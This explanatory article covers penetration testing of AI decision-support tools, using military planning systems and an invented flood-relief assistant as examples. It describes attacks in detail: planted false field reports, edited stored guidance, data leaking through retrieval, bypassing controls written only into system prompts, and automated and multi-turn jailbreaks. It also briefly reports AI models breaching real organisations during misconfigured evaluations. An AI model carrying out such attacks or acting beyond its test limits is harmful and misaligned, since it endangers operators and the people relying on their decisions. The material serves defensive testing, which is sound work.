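# Penetration Testing of AI Decision-Support Tools: Methods, Attack Surfaces and Limits

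## AI decision-support tools and how they are built

An AI decision-support tool is software that gathers information and recommends options to a person, who makes the decision. Current versions rely on language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to read reports, look up documents, run calculations through other software and draft plans. Armed forces use these tools to plan operations, hospitals to condense patients' notes, and security teams to summarise alerts from their monitoring systems. Penetration testers attack a tool with permission and within agreed limits, to find its weaknesses before an enemy or a criminal does. Their possible targets depend on which parts the tool has and where each part gets its information.

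### Between advice and action

An AI decision-support tool assembles options from an organisation's own records, and a person chooses among them. It falls between an ordinary chatbot, which only answers what the user types, and a system that carries out actions without a person approving each one. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) similarly divides military software into chatbots that advise commanders, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot execute them, and agents with authority to act alone. A course of action is one complete option for reaching a goal, including who does what, when and with which resources.

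The word "agent" can blur the distinction between tools that support decisions and systems that act. An agent is a language model that works in several steps and can call other software. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025) describes agents as able to carry out complex tasks with minimal human intervention. A decision-support tool can still contain many agents, and if they can only search files and run calculations, the decision stays with the person. If the same agents have permission to send an order to a driver, the tool becomes a system that acts, even though the language model is the same. The difference depends on the permissions on the connected software, so a tester learns more from those than from the product's label.

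### What organisations are building

The best-known military example is Thunderforge. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, gave Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), the military wanted software that could summarise large volumes of planning information, draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically, and compare their advantages and risks. The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) says that Microsoft provides language models, Anduril provides modelling and simulation, and Scale AI builds the agents, "always under human oversight".

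The amount of human oversight is less clear. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, a repost of an IEEE Spectrum report, describes agents that critique war plans and flag weaknesses that human planners missed. The Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. In the same report, Dan Tadross of Scale AI says the design moves the operator from being "in the loop", managing a single process, to being "on the loop", judging the resulting options. A person on the loop may never see the searches and calculations behind those options.

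*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an item in the trade outlet Breaking Defense, reports that both commands were using the software by October 2026. It repeats a claim that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster with no loss of quality, and identifies the tester only as "a leading defense research organization". The same figure appears in the title of Scale AI's sponsored download, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, so it is best read as a vendor's claim until somebody publishes the method.

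COA-GPT is a much smaller system, but its builders published its full instructions, so it shows more clearly how such a tool works. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024), two researchers at the US Army's research laboratory, tested the tool in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, where a friendly force had to cross a river by four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. The model wrote five courses of action for each version of the tool, and the researchers ran each one ten times. A plan gained 10 points for every unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for every friendly unit that was destroyed or retreated over a bridge. With text input alone and no human feedback, COA-GPT beat the earlier machine-learning systems on average. The best version, after human feedback, scored 3.4% below a human expert.

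COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because it gives each unit one command at the start and never revises it, while the human and the rival systems steered throughout. The results also call for caution because the enemy held fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol, and the "human feedback" consisted of the same two written corrections every time. The largest gap for security purposes is that all the input came from the researchers or the game itself, and nobody tried to feed the tool a false report. In July 2026, the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) still called COA-GPT an experimental testbed, then on trial at a large Army exercise in California.

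Some quicker, rougher tools have already been used. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reported on specialists who worked beside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, during the Iran war. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* repeats the details from Vincent's interview with an official. Roughly 33 apps were built in the first two weeks, each with a first working version within 24 hours, and about half were still in use. One app condensed State Department cables about access to bases and airspace. Another summarised a day's aircraft movements and cargo flows in about 15 seconds. The numbers come from one official and have not been independently confirmed. If the pace is right, it left little time for security testing before staff began to use the results.

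Similar functions are spreading into routine office work and into larger military systems such as the US Army's NGC2 command platform. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent that, according to its developer, cut one Army cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. In a security operations centre, the model usually groups and summarises alerts, and an analyst decides which to investigate. Similarly, a clinical tool summarises a patient's record, and the doctor decides on treatment.

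### One request through the software

In a fictional example, a regional emergency office has to supply a town of 6,000 people cut off by floods. An AI assistant reads field reports from the office's own crews and from outside partners, including a charity and a haulage firm. It retrieves stored guidance, calls a route calculator and drafts three courses of action, from which a duty officer chooses one.

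In *DisasterResponseGPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2023) built a similar tool, a chatbot for disaster planning, a year before COA-GPT. They tried it on an invented earthquake in California, where a landslide had blocked the main road into a small city. The user described the situation, objectives, available teams and main problems, then chose one of three plans the software produced and refined it by typing comments. Goecks and Waytowich judged the results comparable to a human's plan, but they tested only one scenario and compared the results with only one human plan.

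In the flood office, the duty officer starts a request by typing, "How can we get food and drinking water to the town for the next three days?" Before passing this question to the model, the software adds standing instructions that the developers wrote in advance, often called the system prompt. These specify the model's role, the form its answer must take and what it must not do.

COA-GPT's standing instructions, a good example of the genre, are written in ordinary prose with a template attached. They tell the model to act as a military commander's assistant, list two permitted commands, require one command for every friendly unit and forbid commands to hostile units. Each course of action must be feasible, acceptable, suitable and clearly different from the others. A few paragraphs of military doctrine follow. The instructions also contain slips. For example, the definition of one command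 calls for four values, but the worked example supplies two. A conventional program would reject this mismatch, whereas a language model usually produces something plausible anyway.

That difference comes from how the model works. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to compute which piece of text, called a token, is likely to come next. It adds one token and repeats this until the answer is complete. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. Because the software normally draws each token from a range of likely ones, the same request can produce different plans on different runs. The game in the COA-GPT experiment is mostly deterministic, so Goecks and Waytowich attribute the spread in their scores to differences among the plans the model wrote.

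Everything the model can take into account for one answer has to fit in its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. The models behind DisasterResponseGPT had windows of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, which limited how many plans the tool could produce. The smaller window held about 3,000 words, including the instructions, conversation and answer. Many current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the flood assistant can take in a whole day's field reports at once. It places them in the same window as the developers' instructions and the officer's question, and the model receives all three as text.

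An emergency office still has more documents than it would want to send with every question. In a step called retrieval, the software searches a document store for passages related to the request and adds the best matches to the model's input, so that the answer draws on them. For the flood question, it might fetch the office's guidance on water rations, a procedure for boat landings and yesterday's report on the state of a bridge. The published versions of COA-GPT and DisasterResponseGPT skipped retrieval because their developers had pasted the guidance into the standing instructions. The survey *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (2025) describes later disaster tools that retrieve from verified documents to reduce invented answers.

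The word "verified" matters in that description. MeriTalk's article also covers an Army chatbot for recruiters that draws on a curated store of approved procedures, so in principle somebody has reviewed each document before it reaches the model. The flood assistant can't rely only on reviewed documents, because field reports are useful while they are fresh. If an official spent two days checking a report about a collapsing road, the convoy would already have left. The assistant therefore combines approved guidance with unchecked reports, some from people the office does not employ.

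With this material in its context window, the model drafts a plan of work, which might be to estimate the daily need, find the open routes, check vehicle weights and compare boats with trucks. Language models are the wrong tool for some of these steps. Bryce Goodman, who leads Thunderforge, gives the example of a plan that sounds convincing but sends a warship through the middle of Australia. Developers therefore connect the model to conventional programs that do arithmetic, search maps or run simulations.

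The model connects to other programs through tool calls. It writes a structured request that names a program and supplies its inputs. The surrounding software detects the request, runs the program and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. An agent is a system that repeats this cycle until the model produces a final answer instead of another request.

Suppose the guidance allows 3 kilograms of food and drinking water per person per day. The town's 6,000 people then need 18,000 kilograms, or 18 tonnes, a day. The office's trucks carry 6 tonnes each and weigh 14 tonnes when loaded, so three loads a day are enough if the trucks can reach the town. The haulage firm has reported that the old bridge can bear 15 tonnes. The model passes that limit to the route calculator, which treats the bridge as open to the trucks and returns a route with a travel time. The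 calculation is correct, but the route's safety depends on a weight limit that came from outside the office.

Military tools make the same kind of call to larger programs. COA-GPT wrote its plans in a fixed data format, and other software translated each line into a command for the game engine. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America’s Decision Advantage*, say that agents developed through Thunderforge "will be designed to" run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test courses of action. This is a vendor's plan, but it shows how much automated work a single request might trigger before a person sees the result.

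The flood assistant now drafts three courses of action. In A, three trucks a day cross the old bridge. In B, boats carry supplies from a landing upstream. In C, aircraft deliver medicine at once, and a convoy follows the next morning by a longer road that avoids the bridge. Each draft lists the vehicles, timings and main risks, with a recommendation at the top.

Reports on the quality of such drafts tend to leave out how the input was prepared. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 in which software produced courses of action in under a minute and 97% were rated viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of theirs were rated viable. But the vendor had cleaned the spreadsheets and translated the written material beforehand. A flood office handling reports overnight would not have a vendor to do this.

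The duty officer reads the three drafts and chooses A. This approval makes the assistant a decision-support tool. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations, so the value of the approval depends on what the officer can check. The officer could open the haulage firm's report and call an engineer about the bridge, but nothing prompts the officer to call if the screen shows only "route open, 55 minutes".

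The software sometimes keeps working after the approval. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* relays a Wired account of demonstrations by the defence contractor Palantir. An analyst asks a chatbot about unusual enemy activity and then requests courses of action. The chatbot suggests an airstrike, artillery or a ground team, and the options go to a commander. After the commander chooses, the software works out troop routes and assigns jamming equipment. The equivalent in the flood office would be driver instructions, which the assistant drafts after the officer has decided and may have stopped reading closely.

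### The security vocabulary

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not allow, or stop it from doing its job. An exploit is an input or technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what they can reach and know. The attack surface is all the places where an attacker can put something into a system or take something out.

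For the flood assistant, one threat model might describe a dishonest employee of the haulage firm who wants the office to hire the firm's trucks. This person can send field reports and knows roughly what the assistant does with them, but has no account on the office's computers. The only part of the attack surface this person can reach is the channel for partner reports. If the software gives the firm's figures the same weight as an engineer's inspection, that is a vulnerability, and a report with a false bridge limit would be an exploit. An office clerk with the same motive could reach much more, including the stored guidance and perhaps the standing instructions. A test that considered only the haulage employee would miss those routes.

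## What a penetration test is and how it differs from other tests

The flood office could hire a penetration tester to find out whether the false bridge report would work. With the office's written permission, the tester would send a report with an invented weight limit for the bridge through the haulage firm's channel and see whether the assistant plans a route over it. The office could learn other things about the assistant from a vulnerability scan, a benchmark or a trial with duty officers. The names for these tests overlap, and "red teaming" can mean almost any of them.

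### The official definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes security guidance for federal agencies that many other organisations also use. Its online glossary entry, *penetration testing*, gives seven definitions from different documents. The fullest comes from SP 800-115, a guide to security testing by Souppaya and Scarfone (2008). It describes testers who "mimic real-world attacks" to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network, often using real attackers' tools on real systems and data. Most penetration tests also look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any single one.

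SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, has a shorter definition, which also applies to its penetration testing control, CA-8. Under this definition, assessors try to get around or break a system's "security features", usually within set constraints. In practice, the constraints are the rules of engagement, a written agreement on what testers may attack, how, when, and when they must stop. The agreement also gives testers the permission that distinguishes a penetration test from an attack.

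Searching for combinations of weaknesses is important when a tool has many parts. Suppose a clerk at the flood office has a weak password, the clerk's account can edit the stored guidance on water rations, and the assistant uses that guidance without further checks. The weak password and the missing checks might each look minor if reported alone, but a tester who uses both can change how much water the town receives.

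The phrase "security features" is harder to apply to AI tools than to something like a login page. The haulage firm's employee has permission to send reports, and the office never built a check that could stop a false weight limit, so sending one doesn't bypass any security feature. On a strict reading of SP 800-53, this case might fall outside a penetration test. Another definition in the NIST glossary, from SP 800-152, fits it better. It describes penetration testing as testing how far a system resists active attempts to compromise its security. An office that wants the bridge covered should name it in the rules of engagement rather than rely on the tester's choice of definition.

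### The neighbouring tests

A vulnerability scan is cheaper than a penetration test and mostly automatic. Scanning software compares a system's programs and settings with lists of known weaknesses and reports any matches. *Penetration Testing*, a guide from the engineers' professional association IEEE, treats scanning as one step in a penetration test, after which testers try to exploit the weaknesses. A scanner might report that the server behind the route calculator runs an outdated program. It would not report that the assistant accepts the haulage firm's figures unchecked, because no list includes that weakness. In *AI Red Teaming*, an article for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa list scanning and penetration testing as separate services and note that CISA had begun to receive requests for penetration tests of language models.

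In a cyber red team exercise, specialists imitate a particular adversary and pursue that adversary's goal against the whole organisation. NIST treats these exercises as an addition to ordinary penetration testing. *CA-8 Penetration Testing* states that penetration tests may take place mainly in a laboratory, while red team exercises can reflect real-world conditions. Red team exercises can include deceptive emails and phone calls, or looking over an employee's shoulder at a screen. The distinction isn't firm, since SP 800-115 describes real attacks on real systems as a common part of penetration testing. The main difference is that a penetration tester looks for exploitable weaknesses within an agreed scope, whereas a red team tests whether a certain kind of adversary would succeed and whether the defenders would notice.

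A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that lets researchers compare models or versions. Goecks and Waytowich's river-crossing game works much like one, because every plan faced the same scripted enemy and earned points by the same rules. An operational test measures how well a tool's intended users do their jobs with it. The planning trial at Nellis Air Force Base was closer to this, although the vendor cleaned the input, which made the trial somewhat less realistic. Neither test was designed to show how a hostile report would affect the tool.

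| Test | Question it answers | Who does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Can someone get past this system's security, within agreed limits? | Authorised security testers | Findings with evidence, likely consequences and suggested fixes |
| Vulnerability scan | Does the system contain weaknesses that are already on a list? | Scanning software, with an analyst to check the matches | A list of possible weaknesses, mostly unproven |
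| Cyber red team exercise | Could a particular adversary reach its goal, and would the defenders notice? | Specialists who imitate that adversary | An account of the attack and the defenders' response |
| AI red teaming | What harmful or unwanted behaviour can people draw out of a model or tool? | Subject experts, crowds or other language models | Examples of bad outputs, sometimes a dataset |
| Benchmark | How well does a model do on a fixed set of tasks? | Developers or researchers, often with automatic scoring | A score that others can compare |
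| Operational test | Can the intended users do their jobs with the tool in realistic conditions? | Those users, with evaluators observing | Measurements of speed, errors and the quality of decisions |

### How "red teaming" changed its meaning

Red teaming began as a way to attack plans. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the ideas behind it back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. The US military was formally using the term by the 1960s, when a red team modelled Soviet behaviour and a blue team represented the United States. The red team's job was to think like the enemy so that officers would discover their wrong assumptions before a war.

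The term then moved into network security, where it meant a simulated break-in to a computer system. A network has an owner, a boundary and people with no right to cross it, so the idea of an enemy carried over easily. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue that this stage established a view of harm as something hostile actors impose on a system.

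That view fits a public chatbot poorly. Anyone with an account may type whatever they like, and the company often worries about the reply itself, which might be hate speech or dangerous instructions. A user can produce such a reply without crossing a boundary. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces today's AI exercises both to the military and security tradition and to public trouble over hacking and content moderation, which led technology companies to enlist ordinary users in testing their systems. This second source helps explain why AI red teaming often involves crowds of volunteers looking for offensive text.

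President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Its examples included discriminatory outputs and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". This definition covers both a tester who finds a rude answer and one who steals the flood office's files. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but people still use the term this broadly.

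All three meanings of "red teaming" can apply to the same military planning software. Thunderforge's agents criticise war plans, which is red teaming in the oldest sense. A security team might red-team the software's network, while the company that supplied the language model red-teamed it for harmful replies before release. A buyer who reads that such a product "has undergone red teaming" learns very little unless the vendor says which kind.

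### What the published exercises had in common

Feffer and colleagues examined what AI developers and researchers did under the name "red-teaming". They compared six exercises described in public reports. Five tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two generations of Anthropic's Claude, and the sixth was a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference where visitors tested several models. For each exercise, they asked who the testers were, what they examined, which threats they had in mind, what resources they had, and what happened to the results. They also sorted 104 research papers by the risk studied and the method of attack.

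The answers varied on almost every point. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used early results to choose the next targets. One exercise focused on national security risks, but more had broad goals, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. The testers were invited experts, paid or volunteer crowds, or other language models. Crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two developers reported six or seven months of red teaming before release. Most testers could only send requests to the model, but some experts received versions without the usual safeguards.

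These choices affected what the testers found. When time was short, some crowd members kept returning to a type of harm that was easy to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untried. Of the 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with risks on which people disagree, such as what counts as offensive. Another 19 dealt only with outputs that nobody would defend, such as leaked private data. Such outputs would usually matter more to the buyer of a planning tool. Some papers assumed the attacker could only type messages, while others assumed the attacker could tamper with the model's training.

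Reporting was just as uneven. The testers published specific examples of bad behaviour in only three of the six cases, although one of those releases contained 38,961 attacks. They found problems in every exercise, but no developer withheld its model as a result, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked.

Feffer and colleagues therefore warned that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a visible precaution that reassures people without protecting them much. They object to the claims people base on the exercises. In all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so they want developers to keep doing it alongside other evaluations. They also propose a list of questions for each exercise, including whether the testers' resources match those of a real adversary and who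 must fix what the testers find.

The six cases date from 2023 or earlier, and the review could cover only what companies chose to publish, so it may have missed more careful work done in private. Still, the complaint persisted with newer models. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, which draws on a December 2024 workshop, concludes that evaluation methods had still not kept pace with AI.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had built or reused collections of hostile prompts for language models. Twenty described red teaming as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts for those that make a model fail. They judged their work by the share of attacks that succeeded, how much of the space they had covered and how varied the prompts were. The other two, trained in language processing, treated red teaming as a problem of recognising bad content, such as hate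 speech or self-contradiction. They judged results by how well they agreed with labels attached to the text in advance.

Nineteen of the 22 participants worked only with single prompts and replies, and three studied longer conversations. This work is very different from testing a tool that retrieves documents and calls a route calculator. However, the sample may exaggerate the difference, because fifteen participants were doctoral students, only three came from industry, and the recruitment rules excluded projects centred on security exploits. The study shows how people who build prompt collections understand red teaming, but professional penetration testers might have given different answers.

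### Is AI red teaming a branch of cyber red teaming?

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming, and that testers should organise it accordingly. They reason that a chatbot or a self-driving car contains one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and attackers take whichever way in is easiest. Testers therefore need to check both the model, which a hostile document could manipulate, and the surrounding software, which could have a weak password. Parts that are safe individually can also become unsafe in combination.

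A comparison of the test stages covered in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming shows how separate the two fields are. All the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, but none of the cyber papers did. The AI papers reported no work on four other stages: agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand, scanning, analysing vulnerabilities, and exploiting conventional software.

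Papers on AI red teaming attack an AI component almost by definition, so the four empty stages are the more informative part of the count. But they show only what researchers wrote up. An academic who tests a public model independently has no owner to agree terms with, and commercial teams may cover these stages without publishing anything. Sinha and Feffer co-wrote both papers, so the 2025 argument doesn't independently confirm the 2024 review.

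Sinha and colleagues particularly want AI testers to adopt adversary emulation and written rules of engagement. In adversary emulation, testers describe a realistic attacker's goals, resources and usual methods, then act accordingly. For the flood office, this would mean starting with the haulage employee who wants more business and can send reports, and leaving aside exotic attacks that need a copy of the model. Rules of engagement set the scope of the test, protect honest testers from legal trouble and specify who will be told the results. As an example of poor coordination, Sinha and colleagues cite a flaw that let researchers extract training data from a model. OpenAI fixed it after the researchers reported it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

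They accept that AI differs from ordinary software. Many of its weaknesses have no known fix, so testers may have to recommend limiting what the model can access, whereas a conventional report would recommend a patch. Its failures can also be hard to predict and to explain afterwards. But cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and networked household devices, and they think it can expand to cover AI as well.

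Critics of this approach point out that AI models can cause harm without being attacked. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofmann and others, in which language models assigned lower-status jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African American English than to speakers of Standard American English. A test plan built around hostile actors is not designed to find that kind of bias. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teaming has narrowed from an exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in single models. They want mixed teams to examine how models, users and surroundings affect one another, from the first design to daily use. Some critics go further and call for separate centres to handle reports of AI flaws, because they fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still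 changing quickly.

The camps disagree mainly about whether a test has to begin with an adversary, and they overlap elsewhere. Majumdar and colleagues also draw on cybersecurity, and they share Sinha and colleagues' complaint that testers look too much at the model and too little at the system around it. Sinha and colleagues accept social harms as a possible goal of a test and recommend bringing in psychologists or virologists when the subject requires them.

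Spring and Bawa regard AI red teaming as one part of software testing, and point out that software could cause deaths without an attacker long before language models existed. In 1986 faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. They also cite NIST's useful distinction between security, which is resistance to intentional and unauthorised harm, and safety, which means that a system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Penetration testing belongs to security. Sinha and colleagues are persuasive about how to do it, but their critics are right that it leaves much of safety untested. A buyer who wants both tested should request both explicitly, since a tester hired to break in will spend the limited time available on that task.

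### Two hard cases

Suppose the flood office's IT staff send the assistant a fixed list of 500 hostile prompts and count the improper replies. They have permission and the prompts imitate attacks, as in a penetration test, but the staff don't adapt the prompts to the assistant's replies. If prompt 212 makes the assistant reveal part of its standing instructions, the staff don't use them to write prompt 213. Nobody looks for combinations of weaknesses, and if the prompts go straight to the language model, the exercise doesn't test the document store or the route calculator.

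The overnight run is a benchmark, or something like a vulnerability scan when the prompts represent known weaknesses. It is still worth doing because the staff can repeat the same list after every update and compare the results. Penetration testers also use automatic tools to find the easy problems first. The run becomes part of a penetration test when someone reads the replies the next day and uses the leaked instructions to try to reach the stored files. Available software supports both kinds of work, so a buyer can't tell from the tool named on an invoice which kind of test they received. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design*, a review of testing tools, counts 18 that can run tests directly against a model and five that only help testers prepare, and distinguishes benchmarks from more flexible "harnesses".

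Suppose a hospital invites 100 clinicians to look for bad advice from a tool that summarises patients' records. One of them asks an ordinary question about a patient with kidney disease, and the tool recommends a dangerous dose. The discovery is serious, but the exercise isn't a penetration test, because no one has circumvented a security feature. It isn't an operational test either, because the clinicians are looking for mistakes and aren't treating patients at the time. It does count as AI red teaming under Biden's broad definition, as does an exercise that the US military ran for medical uses of chatbots.

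The same event could include a penetration test if the hospital allowed it. A clinician might play a dishonest patient and plant a false statement in the record to see whether the tool repeats it as fact to the next doctor. The planted statement could cause the same injury as the dangerous dose, but preventing it requires the developers to control who can write to the record and how the tool uses its contents. To prevent the dangerous dose, they have to improve the tool's medical answers or stop it from giving them.

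## How a penetration test of an AI tool is carried out

A penetration test of an AI tool follows the same stages as a test of other software. The tester and the owner agree on limits, the tester studies and attacks the system, the owner repairs the weaknesses, and the tester checks the repairs. However, a language model may give a safe answer on one run and a dangerous one on the next, and its supplier may replace it while the rest of the tool stays the same. The tester also has to judge whether the model's answer shows that an attack succeeded, which is harder than checking whether a stolen password worked.

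OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, has several overlapping documents on testing AI. *AI security testing* gives a detailed procedure in eight steps, from defining the scope to retesting after repairs, with extra instructions for agents and for tools that use retrieval. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers the model, how developers have built it into a product, the infrastructure and the product's behaviour in use. The AI Testing Guide has a chapter on threat modelling, followed by chapters on testing the application, model, infrastructure and data. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* dates version 1.0 to November 2025. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page also lists a GenAI Red Teaming Manual, which has eight phases. A contract that promises "testing to OWASP standards" could refer to any of these, so the buyer should ask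 which.

### Scope and rules of engagement

The AI Research Center, in *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, advises owners to first identify the decision the test should inform and name the person who will make it. For the flood office, the decision might be whether the assistant may use partners' reports before staff have checked them, and the head of the office would make it. Settling this early keeps testers from drifting towards the failures that are easiest to produce, such as rude replies from the assistant.

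The rules of engagement must then specify what the tester will attack. Naming only the model is too vague, because the same model can behave differently with other standing instructions, documents or permissions. The office would list the model's exact version, the standing instructions, the contents of the document store, the route calculator, any filters and the permissions of each account. If the model's supplier keeps some details secret, the tester should record them as unknown rather than guess. OWASP recommends testing with the same versions and settings as the working tool, and sending attacks through the whole system so that its filters have a chance to block them.

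The rules also limit what the tester may do. In the flood office, the tester may send invented reports through the partners' channel and use a clerk's test account, but may not contact real drivers or read residents' medical details. The test stops if a real flood begins, if a test message reaches anyone outside, or if the tester comes across real personal data. One named person can stop the test at any hour.

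Tests of tools that can take actions need their own accounts and an isolated network, because a successful attack may reach systems outside the test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The flood office would therefore build a copy of the assistant with the same model and settings, but with fictional residents and with drivers' phone numbers that connect to the tester's phone.

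### Threat model, access and inventory

The flood office's threat model already includes the haulage employee and the clerk. It might also include a volunteer coordinator at the charity, who has a partner login and is curious about which residents need medicine. None of them could tamper with the language model's training, so the tester can leave that attack out of the test and record the omission.

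Next, the owner and tester agree how much the tester may see. A tester with an outside view can see and do only what an outsider can, which for the haulage employee means sending reports and watching what the office does. A tester with partial knowledge might also see the standing instructions and a diagram of the software. A tester with full access sees the prompts, code and weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output). An office that rents its model from a supplier can't hand over the weights, so it can offer access only to the rest.

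Testers with more access work faster. For example, a tester who can read the assistant's standing instructions doesn't have to guess how it treats a partner's report. But an attack found with full access may depend on knowledge no outsider could get, so the tester should try to repeat it without that access.

Withholding a copy of the model protects its owner less than it might seem. In one of OWASP's examples, the target estimates a horse's age from a photograph, and the tester can't get a copy of the model. The tester trains an imitation on a database of horse pictures, creates images that mislead it, and finds that some of them also fool the original. The threat model in that example included a machine-learning expert with several days available. The flood office can probably rule out such an attacker, but a military planning staff could not.

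The tester then lists everything that enters or leaves the tool. For the flood assistant, this includes the officer's questions, the partners' reports and the driver instructions. The tester should also trace what happens to old material. If an engineer corrects a bridge report at noon, the search index may still hold the morning's version. OWASP recommends checking that a correction or deletion reaches every copy.

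After completing the inventory, the tester writes test cases and decides what will count as success before running them. In the three cases below, the test copy contains an engineer's inspection that limits the old bridge to 10 tonnes. A loaded truck weighs 14 tonnes.

| Test case | Attacker's access | Goal | Evidence of success | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False bridge limit | Haulage employee who can send partner reports but has no account | Get the office to send loaded trucks over the old bridge | A draft recommends the bridge for 14-tonne trucks after a report of a 15-tonne limit, but not without that report | The route calculator accepts weight limits only from engineers' inspections |
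| Altered ration guidance | Clerk whose account can edit stored guidance | Cut the supplies sent to the town | Retrieval returns the edited guidance, and the daily total in the draft falls from 18 tonnes to 9 | A second person must approve changes to guidance |
| Residents' medical details | Charity coordinator with a partner login | Learn which residents need medicine | The document store returns a restricted passage to the partner login, even if the draft leaves it out | The store checks each account's permissions before it returns anything |

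In the third case, OWASP treats the test as failed even when the model does not use the passage, because the data has already left the place where the permissions applied. A tester who read only the finished drafts would miss this failure.

### Attempts by hand

The tester first runs the tool on input that has not been tampered with. In the bridge case, the tester asks for a supply plan with no false report in the system and checks that the assistant keeps the trucks off the old bridge. If it sends them over the bridge anyway, the assistant is already faulty, and a later run with a false report would not show whether the attack worked.

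The tester then sends the false report through the partners' channel, as the haulage employee would, and checks separately whether retrieval puts the report in the model's input and whether the draft changes. If the report never reaches the model, a safe plan may only mean that the search ranked the report too low that time. The tester should therefore ask the questions a duty officer would ask, not one written to bring up the planted report.

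One run of each case isn't enough. If the tester repeats the bridge case 20 times and the trucks cross the bridge in 7 of the drafts, a single run would probably have missed the problem. OWASP therefore asks testers to report how often they could reproduce a result, and warns them not to dismiss a rare outcome that would do great harm.

Longer conversations need separate tests, because an attack that fails in one exchange may succeed over several. The duty officer refines a plan by typing comments, and the false report can stay in the context window throughout. The tester would repeat the case with ten rounds of comments and check the final plan as well as the first draft.

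Some controls turn out to exist only as a sentence in the model's standing instructions. Suppose that sentence forbids sending instructions to drivers until the officer approves a plan. The tester can bypass the model and submit a request directly to the messaging program before approval. If the program sends the message, the approval step depends on the model following that sentence, and anything that misleads the model could remove the control. Conventional software testers routinely make this kind of check, which requires no skill with language models.

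OWASP also suggests testing the people who approve the output. A tester might mark a request as urgent, or hide a dangerous option among thirty routine approvals, and see whether the officer still notices the problem. This involves deceiving staff, so the rules of engagement should explicitly permit it. The team also needs someone who knows flood transport, because a security specialist may be good at planting reports but unable to tell a bad convoy plan from a merely unusual one.

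### Automated attempts

A person can try only a limited number of versions of a false report in a day, so automated tools use one language model to attack another. The attacking model writes an attempt, and a program sends it to the target, the tool under test. A scorer then rates how far the attempt succeeded, and the attacking model uses the score and the target's reply to write a better attempt. The loop ends when an attempt works or the tester's budget runs out.

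In the bridge case, the attacking model would write different false reports and the program would submit them through the partners' channel. The scorer could be a few lines of ordinary code that compare each truck's weight with the inspected limit of every bridge on its route. It would be harder to score whether a draft misleads the officer about a risk, because that depends on tone, emphasis and what the officer already knows. Developers often use another language model for such judgements, but it also makes mistakes.

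*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that also sets up the loop. All three authors work for Dreadnode, the security company whose platform the agent runs on. The tester types a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses an attack method, writes a script, runs it and reports the results. It draws on more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of rewording or encoding a request, and 130 scorers.

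Dheekonda and colleagues tried the agent on Llama Scout, a language model from Meta, with 68 goals such as getting the model to write malicious software or biased job advertisements. The agent used three attack methods, including Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns. In about three hours, the agent made 674 attacks with 7,727 attempts, and the testers wrote no code. They reported an attack success rate of 85%.

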